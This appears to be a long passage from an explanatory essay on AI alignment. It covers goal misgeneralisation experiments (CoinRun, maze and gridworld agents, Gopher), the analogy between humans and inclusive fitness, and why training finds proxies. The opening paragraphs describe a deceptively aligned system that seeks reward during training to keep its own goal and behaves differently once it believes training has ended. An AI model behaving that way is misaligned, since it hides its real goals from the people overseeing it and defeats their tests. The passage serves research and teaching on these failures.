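A behavioural test puts the system in a situation where pursuing the objective and pursuing a proxy would lead to different actions. The mazes with blue doors do this, and researchers did it in the video game CoinRun by moving the coin that an agent had learned to reach. The system has to stay competent during the test, because incompetent behaviour gives little evidence of any goal. The system's beliefs also affect how its behaviour should be interpreted. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that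 presses a button which turns on a lamp ten seconds later. If someone cuts the wire and the agent keeps pressing, it may be pursuing button presses, or it may be pursuing light and not yet have learned that the button is broken. The test can also only distinguish between objectives that the experimenter thought of, and the robot that prefers corner B would pass it for as long as it believed that training was still going on.

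The remaining test keeps the task the same but changes what the system believes about its reward. A system that starts doing whatever it now believes earns reward is probably seeking reward, whereas one that pursues a proxy should behave as before. The test works only on systems that can hold beliefs about their reward, which excludes the thermostat and the simple maze agent but not language models. Researchers have tried it on language models, but a model might change its behaviour because it took the new information as a hint about what its user wants. A deceptively aligned system would also change its behaviour, because during training it seeks reward to keep its own goal. To expose the robot in the corner example, its trainers would have to convince it that training was over, and then it would go to B.

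## Why humans do not aim at inclusive fitness

Humans have scored well on inclusive fitness, since everyone alive descends from an unbroken line of ancestors who reproduced. Some people also know the objective, which biologists defined in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky claims that people do not pursue it. If they did, learning what raises inclusive fitness would change what they do, but for most people it changes very little.

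### How people treat chances to spread their genes

Contraception is the usual example. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky notes that people have no instinctive revulsion at condoms, and that sex produces pleasure whether or not it could lead to a child. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put fertility worldwide at about 2.3 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself, and China, Italy, South Korea and Spain were below 1.4. Parents with fewer children can invest more in each, which may lead to more grandchildren, but where nearly all children survive, having two children instead of four yields as many grandchildren only if each child has twice as many children of their own.

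Sperm donation is a cleaner case because it demands so little of the donor. A man with twenty children by donation has passed on ten times as many copies of his genes as a father of two, and other people pay for their upbringing. Men who wanted to maximise their inclusive fitness would compete and pay to donate, but in fact sperm banks pay the donors. Egg donation requires hormone injections and a minor operation, but it also gives the donor a genetic child whom somebody else will carry and raise, and few women seek it out for that reason.

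People who adopt an unrelated child love and raise that child even though doing so does not increase their inclusive fitness. In Hamilton's rule, their relatedness to the child, r, is zero, so rb − c equals −c however much the child benefits. Here c is the reproduction the parents give up, which is one child if they could have raised another of their own with the same effort. For the many adoptive parents who could not have done so, c is lower, but the same rule would still favor spending the effort on nieces and nephews.

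People also pursue things that selection never had a chance to favour. Donald Symons's *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (1990) describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. About half the men and a third of the women smoked, with obvious damage to their health. To get a twelve-hour supply, some would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day. The men who smoked heavily had fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions had more trouble finding wives.

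Soares asks people to imagine offers that a fitness maximiser should accept. In one, your enjoyment of beautiful scenery is replaced with a mechanism that calculates where to settle, and does a better job of leading you to safe places with plenty of food. If the change would make you less attractive to mates, that is fixed too. In a harsher version, you die at once and your atoms are used to make a being that does everything possible to spread your genes. Soares expects nearly everyone to find this abhorrent. These are thought experiments, not data, and he grants that small changes to human psychology are unlikely to raise fitness much, because selection would probably have found them already. But he needs to show only that people regularly give up fitness for other things. He keeps this separate from his more controversial claim that an AI which valued goodness only as much as humans value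 fitness would make a poor future.

### Adaptation-executers

The line that organisms are adaptation-executers, which Yudkowsky used in 2007, comes from Tooby and Cosmides' chapter *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives the next sentence, which explains why they are. Natural selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. It can only change how common a design becomes, according to how well earlier copies of it did on average. An adaptation is a part of the design that spread because it solved a recurring problem, and the organism uses it in whatever circumstances arise.

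According to the wiki entry, if taste buds aimed at fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. Symons suggests that fast food may reveal more about the adaptations behind human appetite than the diet of hunter-gatherers does, because fast-food makers concentrate the sugar, salt and fat those adaptations respond to.

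The nut-hiding squirrel is another adaptation-executer, and the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives some evidence that it plans little. The few studies on the subject found that squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70% of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where most of them are. A squirrel planning for winter would have good reason to choose places it could remember. Similarly, beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that an experimenter has silenced.

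*The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives an example in humans. Children who spend their first years in close company usually feel little sexual interest in one another as adults. Among our ancestors such children were mostly siblings, so this mechanism, called the Westermarck effect, prevented inbreeding. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and they too grew up with little sexual interest in each other, avoiding suitable partners for no biological benefit. The mechanism responds to childhood company rather than to relatedness itself, and in the kibbutz childhood company no longer indicated relatedness.

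### Organisms as if they maximised fitness

Biologists argued about this before anyone applied it to AI. In the 1980s, some researchers explained human behaviour by how it contributes to people's current fitness. Robin Dunbar, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote, suggested that the variety of social systems within a species might follow from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", applied in different surroundings. On this view, a researcher studying the kibbutz would look for the advantage in avoiding childhood companions as mates. The researcher might propose that strangers are easier to deceive and therefore easier to manipulate as mates. Tooby and Cosmides complain that anyone can always construct such an account by adding enough circumstances.

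Symons adds that present reproductive success can be misleading evidence even when a trait is an adaptation. If fever helps mammals fight infection, the animals with the highest fevers may still leave the fewest offspring because they were the sickest to begin with.

Tooby and Cosmides do not object to treating organisms as fitness maximisers when building models or thinking up experiments, but they do object to taking the description literally. They think people confuse two feedback processes that look alike. In one, selection keeps the designs that reproduce well. In the other, systems in some brains compare the world with an internal goal and act to close the gap. This confusion leads people to conclude that the "goal" of selection must be the goal inside the brain. The psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson made a similar point in 1988, when they wrote that no one imagines fitness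 "is a superordinate 'goal' in any direct sense". *Response to Buller*, a defence of evolutionary psychology against one of its critics, quotes the passage.

The biologist Alan Grafen has done the most to give the phrase "as if" a precise meaning. In his "formal Darwinism" project, he proved links between the equations for changing gene frequencies and the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available strategy. The quantity this imaginary agent maximises is inclusive fitness. These links concern designs and averages. Symons quotes Grafen's 1988 definition of fitness as "the number of offspring that a given design of animal will on average produce". If lightning kills a healthy young deer, the deer leaves no offspring, but the fitness of its design does not change.

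In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha argues that it is reasonable to describe an organism as an agent whose goal is fitness only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its traits work together towards a single end. He thinks organisms often meet this condition well enough for the description to be more than a figure of speech, but they can fail it when traits that help some of their genes spread hinder others. Tooby and Cosmides raise the same difficulty. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, have their own genes, which children inherit only from their mothers. If a woman has three sons and one daughter, each child carries half of her ordinary genes, but only the daughter can pass on her mitochondrial genes, so no single number measures how well the woman has passed on all her genes.

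Even where the condition holds, it describes how the organism's traits fit together and doesn't determine what its brain represents. A model of a maximising agent predicts the behaviour of an animal that calculates how to leave the most descendants and one with well-tuned urges equally well, until they face a situation in which those urges no longer serve fitness, such as a kibbutz upbringing or a dummy egg in the nest.

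An organism can execute adaptations and still pursue a goal. A forum commenter raised this objection by comparing organisms to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which tries to reach good positions by executing instructions. But Deep Blue contains a formula for scoring positions, and a programmer who changed the formula would change its moves to match. Nobody has found anything in the human brain that scores options by inclusive fitness in this way, and people's responses to condoms and sperm banks suggest that no such thing exists.

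### Why selection did not produce the desire itself

*Thou Art Godshatter* describes a hypothetical person who wants only inclusive fitness. She would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful. After menopause she would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and would then kill herself. Yudkowsky thinks such an agent is possible, though people sometimes tell him it would starve without a separate drive to eat. It would eat if it knew that starving prevents reproduction, and it would investigate things if it knew that curious ancestors had left more descendants.

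All of this depends on what the agent knows, as does Yudkowsky's explanation to Alexander. Alexander had wondered whether animals such as bats have plain moral instincts because they were too dim to use a rule with the exception "unless I get caught". Yudkowsky replied that this is one case of a much more general problem, because nobody knew what led to inclusive fitness in the conditions in which humans evolved. A mutation that makes an animal dislike rotten food helps it at the next meal, but a mutation that makes it want to maximise its inclusive fitness helps only if the animal is also born knowing that rotten food leads to fewer offspring, along with similar facts about predators, cold and everything else that matters.

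Some invented numbers show how much this costs. Suppose that the desire and the knowledge about food each require one mutation, and that each mutation turns up in one birth in a million. If neither is of any use without the other, selection cannot spread the first while waiting for the second, and both will arise together in only one birth in a trillion. The dislike of rotten food needs one mutation and starts to spread at once. (The real numbers of mutations are unknown and surely larger, and the small size of the genome is a further limit on what selection can build in.)

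*Thou Art Godshatter* explains why people still do not pursue inclusive fitness now that they understand it. For millions of years before any animal could reason about distant consequences, animals learned from rewards that their brains produced for eating, building nests, scaring off rivals or having sex. These rewards came soon after the behaviour and were connected to reproduction only in the long run. An animal that liked the taste of apples only had to learn how to get more of them, without knowing anything about fat reserves or the mating season. When the ancestors of humans became able to plan, they used planning to get the same rewards. This required only a small change to the existing system, whereas replacing it with a desire for fitness would have meant rebuilding it from the start. The result was what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire", including the desires for sugar,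 status, music and the company of one's children.

Sympathy may have arisen in the same piecemeal way. In the conversation with Alexander, Yudkowsky suggests that human ancestors already predicted other people by using their own brains to imitate them. Selection could then produce some concern for others by adding a very simple circuit that makes a person feel a little of what they imagine someone else feeling, as when we wince at someone dropping a rock on their foot. People with this tendency did more favours and received more in return, although the feeling does not involve counting favours.

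This explanation treats the fitness maximiser as a better design that selection could not reach. *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* gives some support for that. It compares an evolving species to a ship that must replace its planks one at a time while at sea, and notes that selection can miss a solution obvious to any engineer because the right mutations never occurred. But according to the same passage, selection acting on huge numbers of individuals over enormous periods can also produce designs too subtle for an engineer to have thought of.

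A brain that aimed to maximise inclusive fitness might have been a worse design. It would need time and energy to work out the reproductive consequences of every meal, and would often get them wrong. A built-in dislike of rotten food avoids both problems. A commenter in the debate *are humans misaligned with evolution* similarly argues that genes have been copied very successfully without the bodies they build needing to aim at copying them. Yudkowsky partly agrees, writing that an agent that set out to maximise inclusive fitness would "fall flat on its face" without detailed knowledge of the causes of reproductive success, which biologists have acquired only in the last century.

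If humans who aimed at inclusive fitness would have had higher fitness, but natural selection failed to produce them, a more thorough search might have found them. If they would have had lower fitness, even a perfect search would not have selected them, because aiming at fitness was not the way to achieve it. The second explanation seems more likely for most of human history, because people lacked the knowledge they needed to pursue fitness deliberately. It is much less clear that it holds for people today, who can look up the facts.

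### Whether fitness was ever a fixed target

The writer Kaj Sotala rejects the argument's premise that selection optimised humans for inclusive fitness in the way engineers optimise a network to classify pictures. He argues that selection favours particular traits, which keep changing, and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

He illustrates this with a breeder who likes pale moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for pale colour, 48 carry one pale and one dark, and 16 carry two dark, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all 36 of the first group breed, 36 of the second and 8 of the third. If each moth that breeds passes on 100 gene copies, the next generation gets 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. That is 45 for each original pale copy and 32.5 for each dark one. The pale variant has the higher fitness, but the breeder was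 choosing a colour and never thought about fitness. Whatever is selected has the highest fitness by definition. The same thing happens in nature without a breeder. Birds ate the peppered moths that were easiest to see, so England's moths became darker as factory soot blackened the trees, then paler again when the air improved.

Selection does not always raise average fitness. Sotala cites a textbook example in which some plants of a fruiting bush species evolve trunks. The first trees outcompete the neighbouring bushes by shading them. Once every plant is a tree, they all shade each other and use energy to grow trunks, so they produce less fruit than the bushes did.

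Sotala also disputes the example of contraception. People limited the number of their children long before reliable contraceptives, often by killing or neglecting newborns. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, about a fifth of children died this way, and fieldworkers among the Ayoreo of Bolivia recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. So selection never relied on the desire for sex alone. It also favoured wanting children and wanting to look after them, along with many competing desires, and humans still have all of these. In one 2022 survey, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, while the other 78% had children or wanted them. Sotala infers that humans still pursue what selection favoured, and that an AI trained consistently on one thing might pursue it even more reliably.

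A reader who accepted most of these facts answered that the direction of causation differs between the breeder and the birds. The breeder picks a colour and then arranges which moths reproduce. In the wild, dark colour spread because dark moths survived and reproduced better, and it stopped spreading when they no longer did. Survival and reproduction, rather than a preference for a colour, explain both changes. The reader compared this with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that learned to play the board game Go. A tactic may earn reward early in training, when opponents are weak, and none later, when they have learned to counter it, but the program is scored on winning throughout. Sotala was not persuaded, because every reward in Go pushes the program towards the same kind of final position, whereas selection may favour a bacterium for producing a toxin at one time and for not producing it at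 another.

Sotala and the reader agreed on a good deal. Sotala accepts the weakest version of the argument, that training does not guarantee how a system will behave in new settings, but he rejects the inference that its behaviour there will probably be unrecognisably different from its behaviour in training. The reader thought that the part Sotala accepted was already enough to cause trouble. He pointed out that abstract drives such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death have existed throughout human history, and then within a few generations led people to eradicate smallpox, which no ancestor had attempted.

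Sotala's redescription also makes it impossible for any system to miss its target, because the target is always whatever the system ended up pursuing. One could say that training selected the agent in the red-door mazes for approaching red things, and that it kept doing so when the doors turned blue. That would be true, but it wouldn't help an engineer who wanted the agent to reach doors. The redescription is somewhat easier to defend for natural selection, where nobody wrote down a target beforehand, than for a neural network, whose loss is specified before training starts. The more useful part of his objection is that "care for your children" was a concrete objective, useful to human ancestors in almost every generation, and humans did come to care about it for its own sake. An objective like that may be much easier to instil than one as abstract as inclusive fitness.

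### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell thinks the human example supports the opposite conclusion. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he argues that only the fitness score matters, and that humans have one of the highest of any species. There are more than ten thousand times as many humans as members of a typical great-ape species. If intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproducing, he says, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose people stopped having children, but nobody has found any. He considers it irrelevant that particular individuals fail to reproduce, and even sees this as part of how selection explores the possibilities.

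The lack of ruins is weaker evidence than it looks, because as far as anyone knows only one species has reached human intelligence. It would be strong evidence if many species had reached it and gone on breeding. Cannell himself notes that if humans had died out, nobody would be here to discuss it.

Critics in the comments replied that he had chosen the wrong score, since selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose each member of a stable population normally leaves one surviving offspring. A new gene gives its carriers 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but it also lowers everyone's offspring in proportion to how common it is, by 20% once everyone has it. Carriers always do better than non-carriers, so the gene takes over. Each individual then leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 offspring, and the population shrinks by 12% every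 generation. A gene with the reverse effects would disappear, even though the population would grow if everyone had it.

Cannell answered that relative frequency is an odd measure of success, because a gene that cut a species from a million members to ten would count as fully successful if all ten carried it. He also argued that selection acts between groups and species, which tends to eliminate such genes eventually, and that his conclusion does not depend on the exact formula, since humans are not a failure on any reasonable one. He is right about that on the record so far. But item 16 is about what humans pursue, and they can score well on an objective without pursuing it, just as a bottle cap keeps water in without trying to. His argument is relevant to whether a mismatch harms the objective, and humans show that a species can want other things for a very long time while its numbers grow.

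He does claim that some people have pursued fitness all along. "Be fruitful and multiply" is an ancient commandment, and the old nobility cared a great deal about bloodlines. In a later exchange he said that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could without the modern term. That is a fair reason not to require that people know the textbook definition. Still, someone who wants heirs will make different choices from someone who wants copies of his genes. A nephew is half as closely related to a man as a son is, so a man pursuing inclusive fitness would value two additional nephews as much as one additional son, which few kings without heirs have done.

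Natural selection might also correct the mismatch. Commenters on Cannell's essay noted that people who want many children will leave more descendants, so any genes that contribute to this desire should spread. Suppose that one person in a million carries a variant that doubles the number of surviving children. In the simple haploid model, its odds double every generation, and it reaches half the population after about twenty generations, or 500 years. In the sixty-odd years since the contraceptive pill was introduced, it would have gone from one in a million to about six in a million. Over the same period, fertility has fallen in many countries as they grew richer, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

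## Why training finds proxies before the objective itself

Ancestral animals did not know enough to pursue inclusive fitness. This lack of knowledge cannot fully explain proxies, because agents trained on simple video games also learn them, even when the objective is only to touch a coin.

Part of the explanation is that when two goals always agree in training, as reaching doors and reaching red things did in the mazes, training doesn't push the system from one to the other. Which goal the system learns then depends on other things, such as how easily the network can build it and how early training comes across it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that the result can also depend on the network's random starting parameters. When the goals disagree in a few training situations, training pushes the system towards the better one, but the push can be very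 weak.

### A worked example

The numbers here are an illustration, not measurements. An agent plays levels of a game and earns 1 for reaching a coin and 0 otherwise. The coin lies at the right-hand end in all but a share p of the levels. One possible agent ignores the coin and runs right. It gets the coin in every ordinary level, and where the coin is somewhere else it bumps into it 20% of the time, so its average reward is

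(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8p.

Another possible agent looks for the coin and goes to it. With probability e it mistakes something else for the coin and gets no reward, so its average reward is 1 − e.

| Share of levels with the coin elsewhere (p) | Average of the agent that runs right | The coin-seeker does better if e is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (never) |
| 0.02 | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
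| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

With p = 0, even a perfect coin-seeker only draws level.

Real training adjusts one network and does not choose between two finished agents. Suppose, then, that a single network goes for the coin with probability q and otherwise runs right, and that one parameter, the log-odds of q, controls the mixture. The slope of the average reward with respect to that parameter is

q(1 − q)(0.8p − e).

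Early in training, the network recognises coins poorly. With q = 0.5, e = 0.3 and p = 0.02, the slope is 0.25 × (0.016 − 0.3), or about −0.071, so training makes coin-seeking rarer. Suppose q has fallen to 0.01 by the time the network can recognise coins perfectly. The slope is then 0.0099 × 0.016, or about 0.00016. Training now makes coin-seeking more common, but the push is about 450 times weaker than the earlier push against it. The network may never learn to recognise coins perfectly, because if it seldom acts on its coin detector, it gets little feedback that would improve the detector.

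As long as p is above 0 and the detector is good enough, more training would eventually reverse the result. But an engineer who sees an agent earning 98.4% of the maximum reward has little reason to keep training it.

### CoinRun

This example is based on a real game, CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well agents handle levels they have not seen before. A program generates the levels. The agent's character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles that kill it on contact to reach a single coin at the far right. Collecting the coin gives the only reward.

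Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents in levels where the coin was placed at random somewhere the character could reach. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, which is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Their skills carried over because the training levels varied in many ways, but the coin's position at the end of the level never varied.

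Such an agent still picks up many coins by accident. In one replication, the paper *CoinRun* (2023) found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while an agent that moved right and jumped at random got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In another replication, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that the agent earned almost the same reward. The 20% in the worked example is therefore too low for the real game. At 55.5%, running right would average 1 − 0.445p, and if p = 0.02, a coin-seeker would have to make mistakes in fewer than 0.9% of levels to do better.

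Yet when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in only 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for the coin in the test, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the last fifth of each training level, and their agents then went to coins anywhere in a level. Evidently, either the push towards the coin was stronger than in the worked example, or coins were easier to recognise.

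The proxy was harder to train away in a maze game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and in the test it went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then trained agents with the cheese somewhere in a region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The agents still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

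The CoinRun agent also had a critic, the part of an actor-critic system that predicts future reward. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from the game and found that it predicted much more reward near the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no clear difference. The critic seemed to have learned to value the end wall. To find out whether the actor had too, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through to the other side, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right instead of seeking what the critic valued, so even an accurate critic would not have guaranteed that the actor went for the coin.

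### Goals that training had already scored lower

The training levels in CoinRun contained no evidence against running right, but Shah and colleagues built a game, Monster Gridworld, in which training did provide evidence against the proxy. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no reward. When a monster runs into a shielded agent, both the monster and the shield disappear. The best strategy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

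Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step games in which monsters were nearly always present, then let them play for 200 steps. The agents often kept collecting shields after destroying all the monsters, and so collected fewer apples. Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, so the information that apples were the objective had been available throughout. But an agent that always valued shields still did well in 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step games, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step games.

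Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that a different team had built for other purposes. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given, and during training it could often follow a partner that visited them in the correct order. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a partner that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following this partner despite repeated penalties and did much worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included its past rewards, so in principle it could have used them to detect that following the partner was a mistake.

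Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, did something similar without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted it with ten examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it generated a question about the value of 6 before answering. All ten examples fit the rule "ask at least one question first".

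These experiments do not establish that the networks represent goals internally. Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour, so a task counts as a system's goal in some setting if the system behaves there in a way that amounts to performing the task well, whether or not the network represents it. Langosco and colleagues likewise say they have not demonstrated an inner optimiser. Shah and colleagues also warn that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples give little idea of how often it happens.

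It can also be hard to tell whether a system learned the wrong goal or the reward was wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls the first goal misgeneralisation and the second goal misspecification, and notes that both can happen at once. Shah and colleagues give a possible example in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat model that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative because training included few harmful questions. But OpenAI had told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the model was doing what the reward favoured.

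### How rare the correcting cases can be

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of the worked example. Suppose that total reward in a level always lies between 0 and 1, that pursuing the proxy reduces reward in a share α of training levels, and that training is guaranteed only to come within ε of the best possible average reward. If α is no larger than ε, training could end with a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. At p = 0.02, for example, an agent that runs right averages 0.016 less than the maximum, so training that is guaranteed only to come within 0.02 of the maximum could produce this agent. If the coin is then elsewhere in 90% of the levels the agent encounters after training, its average reward will be 0.28. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not give its probability,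 which depends on which policies the search tends to find.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then measured what share of correcting levels was needed in three maze games, varying it from one in 100,000 to one in ten. In one game, the proxy was the top left corner, where the cheese usually was. In another, it was a dish that usually had the cheese on it. In the third, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys, and the proxy was collecting keys. With ordinary training on random levels, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share was around 10% in the corner and key games, but only around 1% in the dish game. Training for much longer in the dish game helped slightly. So the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

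Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the score the agent gets. One part of the training program looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. In the coin game, an agent that runs right has no regret in ordinary levels and an average regret of 0.8 in levels where the coin is elsewhere. The program would therefore train the agent only on the second kind, where it would average a score of 0.2. An agent that seeks the coin would score higher there even if it misidentified the coin three times out of four. They proved that a policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best score on any mixture of the levels the program can choose from.

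In practice, the program has to find these levels and estimate the regret. In the corner game, every regret-based method tested succeeded even when only 1% of the levels were correcting ones. The best method worked in all three games at every share above zero that was tested, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which is unavailable for most real tasks. In the key game, a version that had to estimate this score did worse than ordinary training. If none of the supplied levels are correcting ones, the program can help only if it can create some by editing levels. The reward also has to be right in those unusual levels, which is hard to ensure when the objective is more complicated than reaching the cheese.

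### Three sources of error

Running right fails because the training levels differ from those in use, but a trained system can fall short of its objective for other reasons too. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that it won't the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. The assumption is that training produces a model which actually minimises the loss over the situations it will meet in use. They divide the shortfall into three parts:

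L(f̂) − L(f*) = optimisation error + estimation error + approximation error.

L is the average loss in use, f̂ is the trained model, and f* is the function with the lowest possible L. The approximation error is the gap in L between f* and the best model that the network's design can express. The estimation error is the further loss from choosing the model that does best on the training data, which may not be the one that does best in use. The optimisation error comes from stopping the search before it finds the model that does best on the training data.

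In the coin game, suppose the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level but of only half the levels in use. A perfect agent would average 1. This network's vision is slightly too coarse, so the best coin-seeker it can represent averages 0.99, an approximation error of 0.01. Running right beats that coin-seeker in training, where it scores 1, but averages only 0.6 in use, which adds an estimation error of 0.39. The search stops while the agent still falls into a pit in 5% of levels, which lowers its average to 0.57 and adds an optimisation error of 0.03. The three errors add up to the shortfall of 0.43. More training could remove the 0.03 and a larger network could remove the 0.01, but neither would make the agent go for the coin.

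Maier and colleagues similarly say that only the estimation error changes the objective being optimised, because training then minimises a different average. They also say none of the three errors can be negative, but this is not quite right for the optimisation error, because an agent whose training ended before it had entirely stopped pursuing coins could do better in use than the fully trained one.

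They conclude that the assumption almost certainly fails for any real model, since all three errors are present in practice. This conclusion is hard to dispute but modest. A single misclassified image makes the assumption false, and so does a coin-seeker that is right 99% of the time. The assumption is about how well a model scores, so its failure does not show what the model pursues or how far that is from the objective.

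The division also assumes that the model does not change the situations it encounters. This assumption fails in Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, where an agent earns reward for chopping down trees, which regrow more slowly when fewer are left. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned more. Once it became skilled, it caused a distribution shift by cutting down nearly every tree, and it earned almost nothing for a long time until it learned to leave some standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent could not recover.

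### Wrong beliefs and wrong goals

In item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects wrong beliefs more readily than wrong goals, because reality "hits back" at the beliefs but not at the goals. In the coin game, an agent that believes monsters stand still will soon lose reward by running into them, but an agent whose goal is to run right loses no reward for that goal in any level with the coin at the right-hand end.

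He also thinks there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, and that a good way of learning about one part of it tends to work for other parts. Goals have no single right answer, since a system could have any of countless goals and still be consistent. So he expects abilities to carry over further than goals, and he gives the Moon landings as an example of how far human abilities have carried.

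The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Training corrects a false belief only if the belief causes errors during training. The machine that learned to multiply by 1 from the inputs 0 and 1 was wrong about the square of 3, and more training on those inputs would not have corrected it. Abilities can also fail before goals do. When Shah and colleagues turned the sphere-visiting agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. By definition, goal misgeneralisation includes only cases where a system's abilities survive, so examples of it cannot show that abilities usually last longer than goals.

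Yudkowsky's contrast is stronger for a system that keeps learning after training. An agent that expected a monster to stand still can notice its mistake when the monster moves, even if no one scores its behavior, but when it runs past a coin, nothing it sees contradicts its expectations. Better beliefs may even make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using learned models of the world and of reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the system better at achieving the wrong thing.

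One objection is that richer training data corrects goals as well. Moving the coin in a few levels did this in CoinRun, and longer games did it in Monster Gridworld. Whether training corrects a wrong goal depends on the situations it includes, which engineers can change.

The objection holds wherever engineers can provide the right situations and score them correctly. Shah and colleagues think the hard part is knowing in advance which situations to include, because many things stay the same throughout training without anyone thinking about them. They imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's meetings with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, when they always met in restaurants. During the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, even though it knows she would prefer a video call. The absence of a major world war and the low price of clean water in rich countries might also stay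 constant throughout training. On scoring, Yudkowsky argues in item 20 that human raters make systematic errors, so a system that learned perfectly from their ratings would learn the errors too.

Engineers could instead keep several models that all fit the training data and have the system ask a person whenever they disagree. A model that runs right and one that seeks the coin would disagree in just the levels where the difference matters. But the engineers would first have to find both models, and Shah and colleagues note that a system that acts only when all its models agree may be too cautious to be useful.

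### What makes a proxy easy to find

Langosco and colleagues argue that a proxy may be easier to learn than the objective because it depends on simpler features, or on features that the network's design happens to favour. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The target in training had always been both yellow and a line, so training had not favoured colour over shape, and the preference must have come from the network or the learning algorithm.

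A proxy may also provide more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a game with twice as many chests as keys, in which only opening a chest earned reward. Keys were scarce, and an agent that looked for them would open plenty of chests along the way. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy for it. In such cases, a limited learner does better by pursuing the proxy, much as animals did better by disliking rotten food than they would have by caring about fitness.

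A proxy that appears early might also last. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that a superintelligence built by gradient descent would probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit goals from them. The worked example shows how that could happen, since the pressure to replace a successful proxy can be very small. But the CoinRun and Monster Gridworld agents trained on more varied situations learned the intended behaviour, whatever they may have pursued at first.

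### Counting goals

Hubinger and colleagues' counting argument gives a separate reason to expect proxies, which is that wrong goals outnumber the right one. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns from a customer's past choices how to weigh cost, stops and night flights when booking for her. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both of her past choices, she took the only non-stop flight. A large share of all possible weights would explain those choices as well as the true ones do, including 1, −5 and 2, which would make the assistant seek out expensive flights at night.

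The chance of a bad result depends on how the assistant chooses among the possible sets of weights. A search for the simplest set would probably give stops a weight of −1 and everything else a weight of 0, which also fits both choices. That assistant would have an incomplete goal, but it wouldn't seek out expensive night flights.

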